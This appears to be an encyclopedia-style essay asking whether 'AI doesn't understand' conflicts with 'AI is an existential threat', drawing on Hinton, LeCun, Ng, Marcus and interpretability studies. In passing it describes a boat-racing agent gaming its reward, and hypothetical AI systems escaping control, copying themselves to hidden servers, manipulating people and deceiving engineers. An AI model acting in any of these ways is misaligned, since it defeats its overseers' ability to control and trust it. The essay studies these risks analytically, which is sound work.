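# Whether AI that lacks understanding can pose an existential threat, and the charge of inconsistency

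## The two claims and what would make them contradict each other

Two claims about artificial intelligence (AI) often appear together in public debate. The first is that AI systems do not understand anything. The large language models behind today's chatbots learn to predict the next word of a text, and on this view they produce fluent sentences without understanding them. The second is that AI poses an existential threat, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some people hold both claims, which critics call inconsistent because they think a machine that cannot understand a sentence could not be capable enough to wipe out humanity. Those who hold both answer that a system can be capable and dangerous without understanding. Versions of the charge have come up in disputes among the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng and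 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and between Marcus and the journalist Casey Newton.

Neither claim is a fringe view. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) reports a survey that asked language-technology researchers whether a model that learns from text alone could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 people, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, note that the three most-cited AI researchers in history signed it. Whether the two claims are consistent is a separate question from whether either is true.

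"Existential" is a much stronger term than "dangerous". Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counted a risk as existential if it could bring a premature end to Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently destroy its potential. The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does. The loss of potential covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is dangerous, but it falls far short of this definition. Even the world wars and the Spanish flu, Bostrom notes, scarcely show on a graph of world population. An example of a blundering machine that hurts people therefore shows that a system can do harm without understanding, but leaves open whether that harm could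 be existential.

### What a contradiction would need

Two claims are inconsistent only if they cannot both be true. "The kettle is empty" is inconsistent with "the kettle is full" but not with "the kettle is hot", even though it would be odd to find a kettle both empty and hot.

Lacking understanding does not by itself stop a thing from being an existential threat. An asteroid understands nothing, yet a big enough one could end the human species. Bostrom counts asteroid impacts among the natural existential risks, though the risk in any given century is very small.

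The critic can fairly reply that nobody fears AI for its mass. People fear it because it might outthink them, and outthinking people sounds like a job for something that understands. But the critic has now added a claim about how AI would do its damage, and the whole charge rests on the addition. Call any claim of this kind a linking premise: it is whatever gets a person from "it does not understand" to "it cannot be an existential threat". There are two main candidates. One concerns ability:

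1. AI systems lack understanding.
2. A system without understanding cannot do what a catastrophe would require (the *ability premise*).
3. So AI systems cannot cause an existential catastrophe.

The other concerns motive:

1. AI systems lack understanding, or lack consciousness.
2. A system without understanding or consciousness has no real goals, and so cannot threaten anyone by itself (the *motive premise*).
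3. So AI systems cannot threaten anyone by themselves.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. Both also depend on the word "cannot", so someone who believes only that a system without understanding is *less likely* to cause a catastrophe faces no contradiction. The motive argument's conclusion may also be weaker than its users want, because "by themselves" leaves open the possibility that people will do terrible things with AI.

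The charge of inconsistency also depends on who believes the linking premise. Suppose a critic accepts the ability premise but the person he is criticizing does not. He can argue that one of her two claims is false, but not that she contradicts herself, because only he accepts the premise that makes the claims conflict. To show that she is inconsistent, he must show either that she is committed to the premise or that no sensible person could deny it.

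Some people hold such premises openly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a think-tank commentary, reports the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that general intelligence presupposes sentience and that language models have no machinery for sentience. If only a generally intelligent machine could endanger humanity, the ability premise follows from this view. The philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program could give a computer understanding, argued from motive rather than ability.

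It is also possible to hold that AI has some understanding without treating it as an existential threat. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* grants that today's models arguably have "a form of intelligence and understanding of the world", but treats existential risk from AI as a hypothetical that distracts from real problems.

### Two senses of "understanding", and capability

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "understand" for two different things. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, separate them by asking whether an imaginary chatbot called Z understands. Anyone can inspect Z's code. It runs on ordinary hardware, beats people at every language test that anyone will ever devise, and seems to have no inner experience. (In philosophy, a "zombie" is a being that behaves exactly as people do but feels nothing.)

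People who say that AI understands have *functional understanding* in mind. People who deny it mean *conscious understanding*, which is grasping meaning as a subject with experience does. Searle denied that computers have this. Goldstein and Stanovsky say that a model functionally understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert, and consciously understands it if it also has subjective experience. Since conscious understanding includes functional understanding, saying only that a system doesn't consciously understand could mean that it performs badly or that it performs superbly without subjective experience, a difference that matters when judging whether it might be a threat.

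Under their functional definition, understanding a task just is doing it well, so the ability premise reduces to the tautology that a system which cannot do dangerous things cannot do them. Hardly anyone who says "it doesn't really understand" means that, since people usually say it about a system that has just done well. It is better to use *functional understanding* to mean having internal models of a subject that let a system answer, predict and act well in new situations, and *capability* to mean what a system can reliably bring about, whatever goes on inside it.

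In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review some evidence from research into how language models compute internally. They distinguish three levels of understanding: having concepts, connecting concepts into facts about the world, and finding the principle behind many facts. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge, so the pattern helped to produce talk of the bridge and didn't just accompany it. Beckmann and Queloz call this a functional analogue of a human concept, but add that the same models also recite memorised text and use shallow shortcuts. If they are right, a model may understand one task, in the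 functional sense, and complete the next without understanding it.

Could a system be very capable with no functional understanding? The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a vast table. Goldstein and Stanovsky answer that a real machine has finite memory and a language has infinitely many sentences, so such a table must fail somewhere. This is the best support for the ability premise, because a machine trying to escape human control would keep meeting unfamiliar situations, and eventually its memorised answers wouldn't cover them.

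However, this supports only a link between functional understanding and *broad* capability, and a catastrophe might require less than broad capability. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI need not reach human level, let alone superintelligence, to become a source of existential risk.

The link to capability looks much weaker for conscious understanding. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, treats intelligence and consciousness as two separate scales. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which makes it close to capability, and argues that existential risk rises with intelligence and, to a first approximation, does not depend on consciousness. If an existing AI were made conscious without becoming more intelligent, he suggests, the result would be a conscious AI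 about as intelligent as a cockroach, or perhaps a mouse, and humanity's chances of survival would not change. He also quotes a similar thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy humanity. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change your prediction. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that predicting and steering events probably do not require consciousness.

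These arguments rely on imagined cases, and VanRullen admits that there is little data on the question. He also says he could be wrong if some abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking, require consciousness. He calls this possibility "conscious supremacy", and it amounts to the ability premise for conscious understanding. Even then, VanRullen expects that developers trying to overcome the limits of unconscious machines would build conscious ones, deliberately or by accident. Those machines would then pose the threat, unless machine consciousness is impossible.

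The motive premise is ambiguous in a similar way, because "goal" can mean either something a subject wants or cares about, or an outcome towards which a system in fact steers. The premise is plausible in the first sense, but to rule out a threat it would have to be true in the second. The Brookings commentary describes AI models, even superintelligent ones, as tools with no purposes of their own, which sounds like the motive premise. It then warns that such a tool could be extremely risky if its makers specify the task badly. Its example is a program learning to play a boat-racing game. The developers rewarded points, and the program learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Whether or not the program wanted the points, it steered towards them, so it had a goal in the second sense.

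A lack of conscious experience might even make AI more dangerous. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, thinks that consciousness is the root of empathy and that machines without it would be "sociopaths". VanRullen treats this as one possibility among others, but it conflicts directly with the motive premise.

### Three routes to catastrophe

How much a linking premise rules out depends on how the catastrophe happens. Three possible routes are loss of control, misuse and delegation accidents.

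*Loss of control* is a catastrophe in which AI systems act against people's interests and nobody can stop them. The research literature uses the phrase more broadly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition from an international scientific assessment, on which systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". It adds that even when regaining control is impossible, the result will not always be extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes systems that actively undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals from people who passively give control away. Either linking premise, if true, would be enough to rule out the active kind, because the system has to plan and evade, and it has to steer towards something that people do not want. The motive premise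 does much less to rule out the passive kind, because people could hand the running of an economy to machines bit by bit even if the machines wanted nothing.

*Misuse* is a catastrophe in which people use AI to do harm. The motive premise is irrelevant here, since a human supplies the motive. The critic needs a demanding form of the ability premise, namely that a system without understanding could not give a murderous person any help that made the difference between failure and success. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, record that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This does not prove that the models would have given such help, but it does show that the companies were unwilling to rely on the demanding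 form of the premise.

A *delegation accident* happens when people give a system a decision that it is not fit to make. Neither premise rules this out, because the system needs no goals and almost no ability, only a connection to something powerful. To rule it out, a critic would have to claim that people do not hand important decisions to machines that fail to understand them. Bengio and colleagues give reason to doubt this when they describe "automation bias", the habit of trusting automated output over evidence to the contrary. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Labelling data is very different from commanding an army, but the habit is the relevant one. In a delegation accident, the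 system's lack of understanding is part of what makes it dangerous. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, makes the related point that the popular description of the models as parrots understates the risks that come from unreliability, scale and misuse.

Critch and Tsimerman sort every imaginable killing of all or almost all humans through AI into five classes, by whether anyone intends to kill and, if so, who. In the first class nobody does, and in the other four the intent belongs to a state, an institution, an individual, or the AI itself. If the motive premise is true, it rules out only the last class.

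In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, rival states program "red lines" into fleets of armed drones, and each automatic response triggers a larger one until almost everyone is dead. They classify this as harm by states, because the states built the drones to kill, but it is also an accident caused by delegating decisions to machines. The stories describe how such disasters could happen but give no evidence of how likely they are. Most of them also assume very capable machines, so the ability premise would rule out far more of them than the motive premise does.

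This count can change with the definition of existential risk. VanRullen describes it as the threat from a system with both the capability and the objective to eradicate humanity, and sets misuse aside in a footnote because that danger comes mostly from the user. Under this definition, the motive premise would settle nearly the whole question. It settles much less under Bostrom's definition, which depends only on the outcome.

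### Whether the claims are about the same systems

"Today's language models do not understand" and "some future system threatens us" are claims about different systems, so a person can believe both without contradiction. A reader commenting in November 2023 on a newsletter post by Marcus (2023) argued similarly that a hydrogen bomb is dangerous whether or not a power reactor can explode in the same way. The Brookings commentary also separates the two claims. It lists what current models cannot do and attributes existential danger only to generally intelligent systems, which it forecast in July 2025 to be remote. The position is consistent even if that forecast is wrong.

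This defense is not available to everyone. Anyone who thinks, as Searle did, that no program could ever produce understanding is making a claim about future computers as well as present ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests pathways by which existing systems could add to existential risks from other sources. Someone who accepts these pathways and also says that today's models understand nothing is making both claims about the same machines. They need another way to defend the two claims together, and the natural one would be to argue that the danger can arise through a pathway that requires little understanding.

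### The test of shared reasons

When both claims are about the same system, their consistency depends on why the speaker denies that it understands. The claims contradict each other if her reason is that the system lacks an ability it would need to cause the catastrophe she describes.

Someone who says that a certain model does not understand because it cannot plan or reason contradicts herself if she also fears that the same model will copy itself onto hidden servers, wait, and outmanoeuvre the authorities, since all of that requires planning. She can avoid the contradiction only by changing her position. She might say that the danger is misuse, where a human does the planning, that she meant a future system, or that her reason for denying the model understanding was too broad.

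The claim that the model does not understand because it has no experience implies nothing about what the model can do. Someone who makes this claim can therefore tell the story of the hidden servers without contradicting herself, unless she also believes that planning requires experience.

Real speakers are often vaguer than either. "It only predicts the next word" is a popular reason, but it could mean almost anything about what a system can do. Lin warns against inferring a system's abilities from how its makers trained it. His example is GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This is only one test in one field, but it shows that word prediction alone doesn't determine what the whole system can do. A critic therefore can't identify a contradiction until the speaker explains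 what she thinks word prediction prevents the system from doing.

For the two claims to contradict each other, the ability that one denies must also match the ability that the other requires, in both kind and degree. Bengio and colleagues call present capabilities "jagged" because leading systems write code and answer expert questions in science, yet struggle to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Someone who denies that AI understands because it miscounts objects has said little about whether it could cause a catastrophe. Its trouble recovering from errors is more relevant, because an AI would have to recover from many errors during a long campaign against human control.

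### Contradiction and tension

Suppose the test finds no contradiction. The critic may still feel that the two claims pull against each other, and he may be right. An example with invented numbers shows how. A woman thinks there is a 20% chance that AI comes to understand, in the functional sense. If it does, she puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10%. If it does not, she puts it at 2%. Her overall figure is

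0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 2% + 1.6% = 3.6%.

Then something convinces her that AI never will understand. Her figure drops to 2%. It does not drop to zero.

The two claims are in tension because, on her own estimates, evidence that AI lacks understanding is also evidence against catastrophe. If she says AI will never understand, her other estimates imply that the risk falls by nearly half, from 3.6% to 2%. The critic is right to call her inconsistent if she still puts it at 3.6%. But he cannot bring her estimate to zero just by pointing out that AI lacks understanding. He would have to persuade her to lower the 2% itself, and it would reach zero only if she became completely certain that AI without understanding cannot cause a catastrophe.

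She may even think the ability premise is probably true. Suppose she is 80% confident in it and thinks that, if it is false, a system without understanding is just as risky as one with it. Her figure for a world without understanding is then 0.80 × 0% + 0.20 × 10% = 2%, the same as the figure she started with. All of that 2% comes from the chance that the ability premise is false. Bostrom argues more generally that when an analysis gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may easily be larger, and most of the risk may lie there.

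Someone who worries mainly about delegation accidents might instead reverse the two figures, putting the risk at 2% if AI comes to understand and 10% if it does not. Learning that AI will never understand would then raise their overall estimate from 8.4% to 10%.

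## Hinton, LeCun, Ng and Marcus on whether the danger depends on understanding

Geoffrey Hinton, who believes the danger is real, has given one of the clearest statements that it depends on understanding. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, the layered software behind today's language models. In the spring of 2023 he left Google and began warning about the technology. On 30 May that year, the day the one-sentence statement on extinction came out with his signature (Goudarzi, 2023), a New Statesman reporter asked him for the strongest argument against his position. Hinton said that Yann LeCun, an old friend who shared the prize with him and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the position was rubbish. "It's all a question", he went on, of whether you think ChatGPT understands what it is saying, and Hinton thinks it does.

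Hinton was naming the best objection to his own view, so the remark shows what he thinks would count against it. If ChatGPT does not understand, his alarm loses much of its support. He seems to accept something close to the ability premise, and he worries because he thinks ChatGPT already understands.

He means understanding in a functional sense. He told the magazine that it is "an updating of what it knows", not a "magic internal essence", and he regards consciousness as a pre-scientific concept that he can do without. He said that when someone asks you to imagine a picnic on a sunny day, your perceptual system produces something in response to a demand for data. In his view, nothing else happens, in people or in machines, and no picture appears on a stage inside your head.

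"Updating what it knows" is too broad a definition of understanding. A spreadsheet updates its totals whenever someone changes a cell, and nobody thinks it understands the accounts. A better argument came up in June 2023, in a public conversation between Hinton and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, the argument is that a language model does more than count which words turn up together. It gives each word a set of features, lets the features interact, and predicts the next word from the interactions. If the predictions are good across many subjects, the features presumably capture something about those subjects, and a spreadsheet has no such features.

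LeCun thinks a system has to act on the physical world to understand it, which a chatbot cannot do. Hinton replied that this is "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. His reply only partly answers LeCun, because an astrophysicist grew up dropping and pushing things and may understand a black hole's mass by extension from that experience. Hinton also conceded that people's understanding of objects changes a lot when they have to handle them, and that ChatGPT describes some aspects of the world that it does not understand. So even on his account, the question is how much ChatGPT understands, and which things.

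For most of his career Hinton assumed that machine learning could not surpass the brain, but early in 2023 he changed his mind. ChatGPT had around a trillion connections, compared with the brain's hundred trillion, yet AI systems already beat people at some tasks, and whatever one part of a network learns becomes available to every other part. He concluded that machines would overtake people much sooner than he had thought. He argued that such machines would seek more control to achieve the goals people set them, that they would be very good at manipulation, and that people would by then depend on them too heavily to switch them off. In this argument, ChatGPT's understanding is only evidence that the dangerous machine is close. In his words, "It's become urgent". If ChatGPT turned out to understand nothing, the later steps would be unaffected, but the machine they describe might be decades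 away.

### Cowen's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that Hinton had undermined his own case. In *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen quotes the passage about ChatGPT and takes it to mean that the risk is significant because ChatGPT has a "sentient understanding" no less valid than a person's. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as able as people in all areas.) Cowen believes that people do have an inner theatre of some kind. But even if there is some intrinsic difference between human minds and AI, he asks, "Why does that make it so hard to imagine highly dangerous AI scenarios?" He adds that he is hardly the biggest pessimist about AI.

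If the difference is one of conscious experience, Cowen is right, though Hinton would probably not disagree. The word "sentient" is Cowen's. The New Statesman reports that Hinton is concerned with capability, not sentience, which he thinks nobody has defined well. Roger Grosse, the Toronto colleague whom Hinton credits with encouraging him to leave Google and speak out, told the magazine that it is "irrelevant" whether powerful AI systems are conscious. According to the article, Grosse thinks these systems can be both clueless and highly capable, which is almost the same pair of claims that critics call inconsistent.

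Cowen's reply is weaker if a lack of understanding limits what an AI can do. Suppose LeCun is right that ChatGPT has no working model of the physical world. It is still easy to imagine a different AI that is dangerous, or a terrorist using a chatbot. But Hinton claims that the danger is likely and near enough to justify raising the alarm, not just that it is imaginable, and the missing model matters for that claim. A system that cannot foresee what happens when somebody shuts off a pump is not going to take over a waterworks, let alone a country. Cowen's question therefore defeats the inference that an AI without understanding poses no danger, but not the inference that it poses less danger, and later.

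He does have a good point about tactics. Hinton rests his case on a likeness between ChatGPT and people, which gives anyone who doubts the likeness a reason to dismiss the risk. Many people do doubt it, including the science writer Philip Ball, whom Cowen quotes. Ball was surprised that Hinton seemed to think deep learning and the human mind differ only in scale, and said that cognitive scientists do not think about cognition that way. Ball may well be right about people, but it would not follow that the machines are safe.

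### LeCun and Ng

Hinton's diagnosis does not quite fit LeCun. In April 2023, according to the New Statesman, LeCun wrote that machines were still "missing something big" and that babies and animals understand how the world works while AI systems do not, which is the disagreement Hinton described. But LeCun also has "no doubt" that superhuman AI will eventually exist, and such an AI would presumably understand a good deal. This doesn't worry him either, because he thinks engineers can give it an objective function, the formula that tells a system what to pursue, that deters it from acting harmfully. Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 prize, replied that the whole experience of deep learning is that such formulas are very hard to get right and that the AI finds loopholes. This dispute is about control, so even if Hinton persuaded LeCun that ChatGPT understands every word, LeCun would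 still have this second reason for calm.

Ng fits Hinton's diagnosis even less well, because the two men seem to have already agreed that chatbots understand to some degree. Ng had said publicly that he did not see how AI could cause human extinction, and he was looking for people who could explain it to him. In their June conversation, he and Hinton agreed that researchers needed to reach a common view on whether chatbots understand, because that would bring them closer together on the risks. Analytics India Magazine often leaves it unclear which man is speaking. In one passage the speaker, probably Ng, gives his personal view that large models appear to be building a model of the world, which suggests some level of understanding. In another, the speaker says "we believe" that the process "involves understanding".

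Hinton and Ng still disagreed about risk after agreeing about understanding. By the end of October, Ng had written in his newsletter that his greatest fear for AI was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would let lobbyists push through stifling regulation, VentureBeat reported. He had also told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks to shut down competition. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Ng said that companies that would rather not compete with open-source AI were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Hinton answered him publicly. Their dispute was not about whether the models understand. This is only one pair of researchers, but they had themselves proposed agreement on understanding as the remedy, and after nearly five months they were further apart on risk.

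### Hinton and Marcus

With Gary Marcus, Hinton had the opposite experience. They disagree completely about understanding and have a lot in common on risk.

Hinton and Marcus had been arguing about neural networks for some thirty years when Hinton left Google. Marcus sent him a note of appreciation and, a few days later, some comments he had written for a newspaper. In his May 2023 post *AI risks, short-term and long*, Marcus reported that they still differed on the technical details but had "very much converged" on a picture of serious risk in both the short and the long term. This is Marcus's account, though he published Hinton's reply with it.

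That autumn the CBS television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Hinton. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus added himself to the official transcript as a third speaker. When Hinton says that the systems understand and are intelligent, Marcus disagrees, though he allows that the question is partly one of definition. He cites a chatbot that had just invented a vote making Liz Cheney Speaker of the House, and another that could learn that Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Pfeiffer without being able to infer that Mary Pfeiffer is his mother. Since the systems can't solve such problems reliably, Marcus says, nobody should attribute understanding to them in any deep sense. In *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, adds his own comments to Marcus's.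 He objects that Marcus has changed the question from understanding to reasoning, and says that his own cat understands a lot of things but clearly doesn't reason, or not very well.

Hinton also gave an example. He told GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. Its answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. The answer also included a warning that if he painted the yellow rooms white, the colours might not match later, which Hinton said he hadn't thought of. Marcus complained that the programme showed a success and none of the failures that other researchers had documented. The complaint is fair, but his own list contains only failures, so neither he nor the programme shows how often the models get such things right.

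Hinton also said that you have to understand a sentence to predict its next word. Marcus answered that with a big enough database of Ancient Greek, he could do a half-decent job by looking up the most similar sentence, without understanding Greek. He then granted that language models do more than look things up. His example shows that good prediction doesn't prove understanding, but it doesn't establish what the models are doing.

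Later in the transcript, Marcus mostly agrees with Hinton about the danger. Hinton worries that AI systems might escape control by rewriting their own code. Marcus shares the worry and adds that they might also escape control because they "don't really know what it is they are doing". Hinton says AI systems will manipulate people because they will have read Machiavelli. Marcus says this is totally right, and that current systems don't understand Machiavelli but don't have to "if they parrot the right bits of text". He is much more worried about people misusing AI than about machines wanting to take over, but agrees that nobody can fully rule out the latter.

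In the Machiavelli remark, Marcus denies the ability premise for one ability, manipulation. Whether he can do so consistently depends on why he denies that the models understand, and his reason is that they cannot reason reliably about things they have not met before. A program that sends a persuasive message to a million people doesn't need to be reliable, because it succeeds if a few thousand of them fall for it. Deceiving the same team of engineers every day for a year does require reliability, because one slip could end the deception, and a system that confidently reports votes in Congress that never happened would slip. So Marcus can consistently fear the first kind of manipulation from the systems he was describing, but if he also feared the second kind from them, he would need to explain how they could manage it.

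Near the end of the interview, Hinton says, "These things do understand," and adds that because they do, people need to think hard about what comes next. Marcus replies that he fully agrees with most of this, "but not quite all". He evidently shares the concern but not Hinton's reason for it, that the systems understand.

Hinton was less friendly in a clip that began to circulate early in 2024. It probably comes from a lecture he gave in Toronto on 27 October 2023 on whether language models understand what they are doing and on the existential risks of developing them unchecked, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. In the clip, Hinton explains that chatbots which make things up are behaving like people, who confabulate all the time. His example is Marcus, who says that neural nets don't really understand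 anything and merely paste together text from the web. Hinton thinks Marcus says this because "he doesn't understand how they work". The networks store no text, only weights, the numbers that set the strength of their connections.

Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, answered that he had only ever offered "pastiche" as an analogy. He added that weights can in effect hold text. The *New York Times*, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, had produced a hundred examples of ChatGPT reconstructing long stretches of its articles from short prompts. On confabulation, he said he had never met a person who would sincerely make up something like ChatGPT's claim that Marcus owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. He conceded that one might attribute "some shallow level" of understanding to the models, but wrote that they lack the deep kind, which would take common sense and causal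 reasoning. Marcus is right that the networks can recite text even though, as Hinton correctly says, they contain no library of sentences, but this does not settle what happens when they are not reciting.

Marcus's other complaint was about LeCun. In 2022, as VentureBeat recalled, LeCun and Hinton both pushed back against Marcus's claim that deep learning had "hit a wall". Marcus says LeCun has since come to agree with him about understanding, and that Hinton knew this from his polite public debate with LeCun in November 2023 but still presented Marcus as a lone crank. If Marcus has the exchange right, his complaint is fair. Although LeCun and Marcus both say the models don't understand, LeCun takes comfort from this and rejects Marcus's worry.

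Hinton does not seem to have called Marcus's two views inconsistent in any published text. In the Toronto clip, he says that Marcus is wrong about understanding, which is a different charge. Someone who believed that AI is dangerous *only* because it understands could accuse Marcus of contradicting himself. Hinton's closing words on *60 Minutes* come close to that belief, but he did not conclude from it that Marcus contradicts himself.

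### Four positions

The four men fill all four combinations of answers.

| | Do language models understand? | Is AI an existential threat? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes. "I believe it definitely understands" (of GPT-4, autumn 2023) | Yes. "My intuition is: we're toast" (May 2023) | Marcus's transcript; New Statesman |
| LeCun | No. Still "missing something big" (14 April 2023) | No. Takeover is "very, very low-probability" (2 April 2023) | New Statesman |
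| Ng | To some extent. Models appear to build a world model (June 2023, in paraphrase) | No. An "overhyped" risk (October 2023) | Analytics India Magazine; VentureBeat |
| Marcus | Not deeply. "At best superficial" (early 2024) | Possibly. "We can't fully rule it out" (of takeover, autumn 2023) | Marcus's answer to Hinton; Marcus's transcript |

The views in the first column are less divided than they look in the table. Hinton says the models understand, but concedes that ChatGPT fails to understand some of what it describes. Marcus says they don't, but concedes a shallow understanding. They may disagree less about what the models do than about how much of it to call understanding. The answers in the second column also differ in scope. LeCun's is about any AI that people might build, while Marcus's "possibly" covers machines that want to take over but not the misuse that worries him more.

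Experts can be confused, so a combination of views isn't consistent just because some of them hold it. But the table is evidence against the claim that no sensible person could deny the link between understanding and danger. Marcus denies that AI must understand to be dangerous, and Ng denies that AI is dangerous if it understands. A critic who relies on the link therefore needs to argue for it rather than assume it.

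LeCun had not changed his mind by October 2024, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. He said language models are not as smart as a house cat and lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. These are all abilities, so his denial that the models understand is relevant to what they could do.

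Hinton said on *60 Minutes* that AI systems probably lacked much self-awareness and in that sense were not conscious. By mid-2026, according to a profile on the aggregator site CEO Interviews, he believed that advanced AI systems were already conscious, and he called the description of them as stochastic parrots "complete nonsense". He rarely stresses the point about consciousness because it "puts people off from the other safety messages". He evidently thinks those messages can stand without it, which is what Cowen wanted him to say.

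### Tests of the models themselves

Anecdotes about feathers and house paint can't settle whether the models have functional understanding. Two more systematic studies, one from each side, get further.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from how people test each other's understanding. A student who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong in the same way. Let *f* be a person's or a model's interpretation of a concept, a rule that marks each relevant text as a valid or an invalid case, and let *f\** be the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set *S* of questions such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f\** on *S* agrees with it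 everywhere, so no human who misunderstands the concept could answer them all correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with *f\** on *S* but differs from it somewhere else. The name comes from the sham villages of Russian legend.

Read literally, this definition means one mistake is enough, so it matters how often models make them. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, to produce an example under some constraint, and to edit one so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples. The reported failure rate for classification was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing,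 so the models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme accurately, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

In a further experiment, models had to produce an example (or a non-example) of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge what they had produced. On the scale where 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence and OpenAI's o3-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers, scored 0.03. This doesn't show that such models have solved the problem, because o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, at 0.66 against 0.46, in another automated test where each model wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers.

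The study provides much of what Marcus was asking for, which is evidence of unreliability that doesn't depend on picking out funny examples. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood these concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with sample errors, not with human scores on the same test. Quite a few people might fail some of the tasks, such as spotting a cognitive bias in an internet forum post. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

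Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside the models instead of marking their answers. They were studying the Claude models of their own company, Anthropic. A language model passes each word of a text through a stack of layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words a given state makes the model more likely to produce, either at once or later on. For each layer *l* they calculated how a small nudge to the state at one position, *h(l, t)*, shifts the final state at that position and all later ones, *h(final, t′)*, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

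J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Multiplying a state by J(l), then applying the step that normally turns a final state into a score for every word, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than what one particular sentence calls for. Gurnee and colleagues could also use the method in reverse, replacing the pattern for one word in a state with the pattern for another.

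Researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it there with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the unstated intermediate step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer directly. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it, and that the "6" did not just come along with the "ant" pattern.

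Another experiment bears on Marcus's example of Tom Cruise's mother, in which a model can use a fact in one direction but not in reverse. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" and asked about the country's capital, language and continent. The same edit changed every answer correctly, so the model was using one shared representation to answer all three questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, features this case, which makes the method look more reliable than the full results do. Across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The failures could mean that the model has no shared representation of those things, or only that the method misses it, since it can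 detect only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

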